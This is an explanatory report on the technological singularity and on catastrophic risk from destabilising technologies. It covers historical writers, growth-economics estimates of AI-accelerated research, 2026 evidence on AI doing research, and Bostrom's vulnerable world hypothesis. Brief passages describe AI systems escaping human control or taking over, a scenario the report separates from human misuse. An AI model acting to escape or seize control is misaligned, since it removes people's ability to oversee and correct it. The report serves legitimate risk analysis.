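# The technological singularity and the risk of catastrophe from destabilising technologies

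## What the singularity means and which dangers are in question

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives change so fast that people can no longer foresee it through ordinary forecasting or steer it through ordinary politics. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a function is no longer well-behaved, for instance because it goes to infinity. Applied to history, the word is a metaphor and doesn't require anything to become infinite.

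The usual account begins with an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so capability rises faster and faster. The loop would take AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. If AI could also replace human researchers in biology, chemistry and engineering, a technology explosion would follow, with a burst of invention across many fields. Next might come an industrial explosion, the rapid growth of physical output once robots and factories can build more robots and factories with little human labour. These processes need not occur together. A loop confined to software might produce highly capable programs but few new machines, and a technology explosion needs only AI that is good enough and plentiful enough to do research, whether or not it is still improving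 itself.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quantify the idea as a century of progress in a decade. They imagine the years after 1925 running ten times faster. About 200 days would then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time, but human thought, elections and committee timetables would not speed up with the laboratories. A government would have to make the same decisions in a tenth of the time.

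The worry concerns destabilising technologies rather than inventions in general, most of which would be welcome at any speed. Destabilising technologies make mass killing easier for many actors or give states new reasons to strike first. A recipe for making a contagious pathogen in an ordinary laboratory would qualify because so many people could follow it. A method of finding every submarine that carries nuclear missiles would also qualify. It would kill nobody by itself, but the country that owns the submarines would have a reason to fire before it lost them.

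### Where the worry comes from

People feared runaway invention before there was any significant AI. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann feared that weapons would advance faster than defences on a planet too small to absorb the effects. He argued that earlier industrial advances had let people act over a wider area in the same time, and that expansion had eased the resulting tensions. By 1955, there was no room left to expand. Even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry might decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

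Von Neumann saw no way to ban only the dangerous part of technology, because "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together". A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and an authority strong enough to provide it could exist only if the political problem were already solved. He declined to predict a nuclear war, but he expected people to gain control of the climate within a few decades and use it in war, which has not happened.

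The word "singularity" comes from a private conversation between von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In an obituary of von Neumann drafted in December 1957, Ulam recalled discussing how accelerating technology seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase and does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam also remembered that von Neumann had thought a new calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War. Ulam thought this forecast was wrong possibly because von Neumann relied too heavily on game theory.

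In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed a mechanism for the acceleration. Engineers would first build a machine with no more mental potential than a lizard, then, at far greater cost, one with the potential of a baby. For a little more money, they could build one with the potential of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before. Good feared that rival machines would come into conflict, and he wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

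In 1965 Good named this loop an "intelligence explosion". He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would design better machines. The first of these machines would be the last invention people needed to make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was hopeful as well as wary, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

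Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) combined von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, feared that superhuman machines would escape human control and might drive humanity extinct. He thought prohibition would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage that somebody will want. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also noted that von Neumann seemed to have meant ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If those riches included weapons, they would be enough to create the danger from destabilising technologies, even without superhuman intelligence.

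In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that individuals and small groups, not only governments, would become able to kill on a mass scale. His concern was with genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). An engineered organism or a self-copying machine can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies would require little except knowledge, a danger Joy called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

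The astronomer Martin Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, feared that one embittered loner, or one person's mistake, could cause disaster through an engineered virus or a cyberattack. He pictured "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine". Yet he doubted that the world would get that far, because such a situation might be too unstable to arise. Millions of people would first gain the means to commit outrages on the scale of the worst terrorism, and repeated attacks might then corrode society.

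By 2014 these fears had reached policy papers. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a brief from a research centre at Oxford, covers both terrorists with synthetic pathogens and states in a new arms race. It acknowledges that any probability must be partly speculative because these events have no historical frequency. The same is true of all the earlier writers, who described mechanisms but had few data. Where they predicted dates they did badly, and Good did worst. Their errors are a reason to distrust later writers' confident predictions about timing, though they do not refute the mechanisms.

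### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

Part of Good's loop now exists. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that AI coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, now play a crucial role in building AI itself, and that this is arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion. In early 2023 the best models did little better than chance on a set of hard science questions, but by early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse report, they outscored people with doctoral training. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. It is much less certain whether this progress will speed up the rest of science and industry. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even a brilliant idea changes nothing until it has gone through procurement and production.

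### Why this is a different danger from AI takeover

Public debate about superintelligence is mostly about Vinge's fear that machines will seize or inherit control. Researchers call this AI takeover, and they usually propose alignment as the remedy, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Alignment would not remove the danger that Joy and Rees described. An AI that does what its user asks could help a murderous user design a pathogen, or help a general staff plan a disarming strike. In these cases people would cause the deaths, deliberately or by accident, using what the AI helped them invent.

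MacAskill and Moorhouse list highly destructive technologies separately from AI takeover among the challenges of an intelligence explosion. They treat the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence as another separate problem. Rendall and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing the rivalry between the United States and China. They count being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war as old dangers of arms races, and losing control to AI as a new one.

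The two dangers sometimes overlap. A hostile AI might use the same engineered virus that a terrorist would, and a war might begin because one state feared that another was about to lose control of its AI systems. Forecasters who give a single probability for "catastrophe caused by AI" usually combine the two dangers, and readers can't work out the probability of each from that figure alone.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

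Estimates of the danger differ enormously, mainly because forecasters are counting different things. Forecasting questions use thresholds of 100,000 deaths, 1 million deaths, 10% of humanity or 15% of humanity. With about 8.3 billion people alive, 10% is 830 million and 15% is about 1.2 billion, so the highest threshold is about 12,000 times the lowest. Covid-19 killed many millions of people, enough to pass the two lower thresholds. The Second World War killed perhaps 3% of the people then alive, well short of the two higher ones. In this report, "global catastrophe" means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, unless another threshold is given.

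A casualty threshold alone does not determine which events count. In 2002 Rees offered a public bet that bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties within six months, in an event beginning by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017 for $400. Casualties ordinarily include the sick and injured, so this was a lower threshold than a million deaths, and Covid-19 passed it easily. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, and Rees (2021) recounts in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* that neither man thought the evidence could yet rule out a leak from a laboratory in Wuhan. They put off settling the bet and conceded that they might never be able to.

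In his best-known estimate, Rees put the odds that present civilisation would survive the century at "no better than fifty-fifty", according to *End of the world?*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology. The estimate does not specify a death toll. Civilisation could collapse with fewer than 830 million deaths, or survive more, so his figure cannot be compared directly with a forecast of 10% mortality.

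The probability assigned to a catastrophe should fall as the death toll used to define it rises. Pinker and Rees agree that wars and pandemics follow distributions with a thick tail, in which extreme events are rare but not astronomically so. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an event killing more than *x* people is proportional to 1/√*x*. Going from 100,000 deaths to 830 million multiplies *x* by 8,300 and so divides the chance by √8,300, or about 91. Someone who gave 9% at the lower threshold should then give about 0.1% at the higher one. If the two figures were quoted without their thresholds, they would seem to reflect a disagreement about the risk, even though one person could consistently hold both.

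### The chain from invention to catastrophe

The path from faster research to mass death has four links. Invention speeds up. A dangerous technology is among the results. Someone uses it, or states fight over it. Defences fail. Each has its doubters:

- Invention may not speed up much, if ideas still have to wait for experiments, factories and buyers.
- Dangerous technologies may be rarer than von Neumann supposed. The opposing view, that some level of technology devastates civilisation by default, is known as the vulnerable world hypothesis.
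- Few people may want to use them. In the exchange that Rees recounts, Pinker argued that the number eager for senseless destruction is small, and smaller still after multiplying by the fraction with the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees replied that one success is too many if the damage spreads worldwide.
- Defences may hold. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They answer that a groundless fear of a first strike could still make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

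A route to catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear first strike, requires all four links to hold. Its probability is therefore the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the links before it. If each link has a probability of 50%, the route has a probability of about 6%. If each has a probability of 80%, the figure is about 41%. A sceptic can rule out a route by refuting any one link, and even a doubtful link lowers the route's probability considerably.

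The believer's advantage is that there are several routes and only one has to hold. The routes do share their opening link, however. Write *p* for the chance that invention speeds up, and *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on for the chance that the other three links hold on each route. If the routes are otherwise independent, the overall probability is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)(1 − *q*₃)…].

With every link still at 50% and four routes, the total is about 21%, more than three times the figure for one route. If *p* is cut from 50% to 5%, the total falls to about 2%. Adding more routes would raise it, but never above 5%. These inputs are made up, and real routes are not independent, since a competent government might block several at once and a reckless one might open several.

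A low *p* would still leave some danger, because von Neumann, Joy and Rees all feared these technologies at the ordinary pace of human research. If the sceptic rightly rejects the first step of the argument, the same inventions might still arrive, but spread over a century in which people could build defences and negotiate treaties.

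## How far AI could speed up invention

If research does not accelerate, the later steps in the chain will not either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, makes the most detailed case for acceleration. They argue that a century's worth of technological progress would more likely than not happen in the decade starting soon after AI matches the combined effort of the world's human researchers. They think AI is fairly likely to reach that point within ten or twenty years. Their argument compares the research effort needed for a tenfold speed-up with the effort AI could supply.

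### A century in a decade, by the numbers

To work out the effort required, they borrow an equation from growth economics, the idea production function:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, which economists measure by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. *S* is research effort, counted in researchers or their equivalent, and α is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ represents crowding. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Both figures come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who assumed the value of λ and then estimated β from data from 1930 to 2015.

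Progress stays steady when extra researchers offset the growing difficulty of ideas, that is, when λ times the growth rate of *S* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. The number of researchers has grown by about 4% a year, so progress should run at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. At that rate, the level of technology multiplies by about 3.5 in a century.

For progress to run ten times faster for ten years, research effort must first jump to about 21.5 times its starting level (10^(1/0.75)) because of crowding. Ideas then get harder to find at ten times the previous rate, so effort must grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. By the end of the decade, the world needs about 620 times the research effort it started with (21.5 × 1.4^10). If effort climbs smoothly instead of jumping at the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world needs roughly 1,000 times the starting effort.

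The supply of AI research effort looks enormous by comparison. When they wrote, in early 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the amount of hardware for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 every year. In their conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human researchers, training runs stop getting bigger and research effort grows only fivefold a year. Effort would still reach about ten million times its starting level, which they calculate would bring roughly three centuries of progress in ten years.

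### Experiments and equipment

The margin is so wide that the exact values of λ and β hardly matter. But the result depends heavily on the form of the equation, because the simple version assumes that research consists only of thinking.

MacAskill and Moorhouse correct for this by splitting research effort into cognitive work *C* and physical inputs *P*, such as bench labour, instruments and pilot plants, so that *S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3. The exponent 0.7 is labour's share of research spending in American data. If *P* stays fixed, cognitive work has to increase about 80-fold at first instead of 21.5-fold, then grow by 57% a year instead of 40%, which makes the total increase over the decade about 7,400-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million.

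This version is still generous, since it implies that enough thinking can always make up for a missing laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a harsher version, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In Trammell's version, a growing population of AI researchers first does the tasks that can be done in parallel, leaving a series of experiments that each depend on the result of the one before. Progress might then rise only with the logarithm of effort. If the formula is set so that 1% more effort today still brings 0.75% more progress, ten million times the effort gives growth of 19.6% a year. That is about 13 times the 1.5% taken as normal in Trammell's version, and the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their conclusion is no longer clear on these assumptions.

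The concession should probably go further. In the conservative scenario, effort reaches ten million times its starting level only at the end of the decade. Under the logarithmic formula, progress would become ten times faster only in the eighth year, and the decade would contain about 70 years of progress.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses a stricter rule, Amdahl's law, which computer engineers apply to programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole can go at most ten times faster, however quickly the rest runs. In the paper, the slow tenth is forming new insights one after another, but the arithmetic would be the same for a clinical trial. The paper applies the rule to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. A tenfold limit would rule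 out anything faster than ten years.

The table compares the four versions. It gives the immediate speed-up from multiplying cognitive effort, before ideas have become any harder to find.

| How effort turns into progress | 620 times the effort | 10 million times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is the only input | 124 times faster | 178,000 times faster |
| Thinking is 70% of the input and equipment is fixed | 29 times faster | 4,700 times faster |
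| Progress rises with the logarithm of effort | 5.8 times faster | 13 times faster |
| A tenth of the work cannot speed up | 9.9 times faster | 10 times faster |

The 178,000-fold speed-up in invention, which nobody expects to happen, shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of formula. That choice depends on whether thinking can replace the other ingredients of research or only complement them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI research, where the scarce ingredients might be human labour, computing power for experiments or computing power for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that essential tasks that lag behind take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually limit how fast all of it can progress.

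MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if particle physics made no progress. They also argue that laboratories with unlimited thinking available would waste far fewer experiments, since it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best possible trial and analysing the data. Simulation could replace some trials, and old data would be worth re-examining. These are good reasons to expect a large speed-up in experimental fields, but they don't establish a tenfold one, because a trial that needs two years to show whether a drug is safe will take two years however well it is designed.

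### The case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against a stronger claim, that an intelligence explosion will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls contentious but worth serious consideration. The claim that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade is arguably one of these, but most of his reasons are also relevant to it.

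He first argues that sustained accelerating growth is so unusual that claims of it need unusually good evidence, and that past extrapolations should make people cautious. A 1960 model fitted world population growth to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad also stresses that good ideas become harder to find. For every billion dollars of research, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies put more labour and money into research. But β in the idea production function already accounts for this decline. Progress slows only if research effort grows too slowly to offset it, so the question is whether AI would make effort grow fast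 enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar reply, calling it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. The assumption is strong, but Thorstad's argument requires only that the effect fade before it compounds very far.

His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations. He finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a single slow process could delay the rest.

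Finally, Thorstad observes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. This argument is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The same players' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Nobody knows which scale is right for measuring research ability.

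Ord's own argument is about whether a singularity in the mathematical sense is possible. Economists often model self-improvement by making the speed of improvement proportional to *A*^*r*, where *A* now stands for the AI's capability. If *r* is above 1, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. Such models treat the feedback as continuous, but AI systems come in generations, and each one has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time. As long as it never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of loops fit before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so capability can't become infinite, however large the gains per loop.

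A true singularity requires the time each loop takes to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first took two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks this very unlikely. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, but they improve a small part of the system and soon stop yielding gains. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a new technology for printing chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while machines replaced people in the loop, settle into a fast exponential, and then level off.

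None of this rules out a century of progress in a decade, which does not require growth to become infinite. Ord warns that if AI research ran ten times faster, even with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the dangers with it. He also shows that measuring returns over a limited stretch of the curve cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on the whole curve.

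### Slow diffusion

Some sceptics accept that the inventions may come but doubt that they would change the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from making products, and both from the long period in which people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. A language model, for example, is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. The large effects come last, and Narayanan expects them to take decades, as they did when factories switched to electricity.

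*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. Yet Rendall and colleagues note that when the same survey asked about technology, more than half the respondents saw at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These answers are somewhat at odds, and Sarma and colleagues warn that the framing of a question can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

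For destabilising technologies, the diffusion argument is stronger when more people have to adopt the invention before it does harm. A government that wants a new missile defence has to pay for it, build it in quantity and train crews, which could take many years after the design is finished. An engineered pathogen might need only one laboratory. Slow diffusion is therefore a much better reason to doubt a sudden shift in the military balance than to doubt the danger from small groups.

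In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also says that his framework is right unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves its own successors. He adds that this possibility does not worry him much. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more worried. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that he has reluctantly come to believe that AI will soon carry out AI research from end to end, after which he thinks the future becomes nearly impossible to forecast.

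### The evidence from 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it should be among the first fields to speed up. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Later that month the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, and OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). A version that a computer could check existed one day after the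 models found the argument, and hardly any other science can test a major result that quickly.

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models, with some help from specialised biology models, designed proteins meant to attach to five chosen targets. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026). A success rate like that saves a great deal of searching, but people still had to make the proteins and test them in a laboratory to find out which ones worked.

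The most important field for the feedback loop is AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found little empirical understanding of what happens when AI automates its own development, and raised the possibility that slow, large experiments would limit any acceleration. Better evidence has since become available.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research judgement, the ability to choose experiments and learn from the results. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent, which was the same for every run, carried them out on one processor with a limit of 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and each model was compared with the best human attempt on each problem. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was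 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then.

This directly supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that better thinking can get more out of scarce experiments. But the quality of the final solutions has not accelerated and still doubles about every 14.6 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI reviewer classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, it found no component that was new to the literature. The models tuned, combined or modified known methods, but so did the human experts. This suggests that the tasks gave little reason to invent anything, so the result doesn't show whether AI could.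 The tasks also gave quick and clear feedback, which real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

AI researchers had expected difficulties of this sort. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two participants thought that ideas would be plentiful and that the hard part would be telling good ones from bad.

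Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

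Both statements could be true. If ideas in AI are getting harder to find, steady progress requires more effort every year, and AI may be supplying part of the increase. AI would then be causing some of the gains without accelerating progress. However, the measured trend was steady, and it is stronger evidence than an executive's remark in an interview. The 2026 results make it hard to argue that AI contributes little to research, but they do not show any experimental field moving at ten times its former pace.

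### Which inventions would come first

The speed-up will almost certainly be uneven. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will accelerate first, and that other sciences will follow only as fast as they can remove delays in checking results. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), written from the viewpoint of a national laboratory, describes a scenario in which reasoning, coding and analysis become abundant. The scarce resources would then be physical access to instruments, validation of results, and human and institutional judgement about which projects to pursue.

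This unevenness weakens one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies as it applies to weapons. A century of average progress, as they count it, could consist largely of theorems and software and include no new missiles. The risk of catastrophe depends on how fast the dangerous fields advance, and those that rely least on physical tests, such as codebreaking and attacks on software, would probably advance first.

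Suppose a weapon normally takes ten years to develop, with six years of design and four years of trials run one after another. If AI makes the design work a hundred times faster but does not speed up the trials, the project still takes slightly over four years, which is about 2.5 times faster overall. Developers could shorten the trials by simulating some of them, or by building more test sites and running several trials at once. Simulation works best when there is already good data from real tests, so it should help more with refining familiar weapons than with inventing unfamiliar ones. Trials can also sometimes be seen by outsiders, which might warn other governments.

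How much testing a user needs depends on the purpose. A device that works nine times out of ten is not reliable enough for a government planning to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in one strike, but somebody who wants to kill indiscriminately may be content with a weapon that probably works.

The limits on testing would loosen if the technology explosion led to an industrial explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that machines have so far complemented human labour, so adding more machines eventually brings little benefit without more people to run them. Sufficiently capable AI and dexterous robots would remove that limit, and the whole industrial base could then keep doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that output could double every few years or even every few months, based on how fast people already build factories and robots. They also see plenty of room for growth, because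 solar collectors covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would capture a hundred times the energy humanity now uses.

In the equation, *P* is then no longer fixed. If laboratories and equipment doubled every year, they would eventually sustain technological progress of about 6.5% a year, roughly five times the present rate, even with no growth in cognitive work. Test sites would also multiply, and weapons could too.

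But an industrial explosion would start slowly. People have to build the first generations of capable robots, and in early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect robots to get cheaper as production grows, as solar panels did, whose price fell by about a fifth each time total installed capacity doubled. If robots followed the same curve, a 100,000-fold rise in cumulative production would make them about 97.5% cheaper, but manufacturers would first have to build a very large number of expensive ones. Weapons that need long physical trials or mass production would therefore probably arrive years after the first burst of software and theory, with the length of the delay set by the mines, factories and power stations that Thorstad points to.

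## Whether some inventions are ruinous by default

Faster invention leads to catastrophe only if some inventions are catastrophic. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, and he credits luck rather than wise policy.

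Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if some glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

In this "easy nukes" world, Szilard could hardly have kept the secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed the reason. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries would have been close to impossible. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen could then have destroyed cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the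 cities, give up electricity and live under constant police surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

The hypothesis itself is more general. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

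- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

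He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity. An economic collapse could meet the definition with far fewer deaths.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not include a date, so no number of safe years could refute it. It is therefore a poor forecast, but it is more useful for sorting dangers by cause, which is how Bostrom mostly uses it.

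### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability is easy nukes. A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Destroying civilisation with easy nukes would take hundreds of attackers, but they wouldn't have to cooperate or even know of one another.

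In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example, a "safe first strike", is a Cold War in which navies could easily track missile submarines, one nuclear explosion could destroy other warheads over a wide area, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever side fired first would have suffered relatively little damage, so fear alone could have started a war that neither government wanted.

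In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the total is ruinous even without a powerful actor. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and ordinary use of fossil fuels heats the planet by 15 or 20°C. Bostrom guesses that a private gain of less than 1% of income might tempt half of humanity into an action with consequences this bad.

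Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that people take by mistake, even when they are well coordinated and have weighed the costs and benefits. In the hypothetical "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a reaction that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Analysis suggests that the chance of this is practically zero, but the analysis could be wrong. American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954, but the yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos had calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

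Easy nukes and the safe first strike correspond to the two kinds of destabilising technology, and they call for different remedies. A safe first strike can appeal to ordinary leaders with ordinary fears, so making a few powerful governments friendlier would help a great deal. That would do almost nothing about easy nukes, because one person in a million is enough to cause a catastrophe with them.

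### The arithmetic of many actors

A simple model shows why such a small fraction matters. Let *N* be the number of people able to carry out an attack, *p* the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks per year is *N* × *p* × *s*. If the attackers act independently, the chance of at least one success in *t* years is approximately

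1 − e^(−*N* × *p* × *s* × *t*).

The table uses *p* = 1 in 100,000 and *s* = 0.1.

| People able to attack | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.995% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows *p* or *s* well. Both would probably change as *N* grew. The first 10,000 people able to make a weapon would be specialists, and their employers could screen them. The next 990,000 would be less carefully selected, which might raise *p*, and less skilled, which should lower *s*. The formula also counts successes rather than deaths. Civilisation might survive the loss of one city a year for some time, but a single pandemic that killed billions would devastate it.

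John Sotos uses nearly the same model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) to estimate how long a civilisation with advanced biotechnology would last, on Earth or elsewhere. If *E* people can end civilisation, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in any year, the probability of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*), and the median lifetime is about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*). Sotos assumes that every attempt succeeds, so his *P* replaces *p* × *s*. With the table's inputs, the median lifetime is 70 years if 10,000 people can attack and about eight months if a million can. He uses the number of authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to gauge how many people might have the skill.

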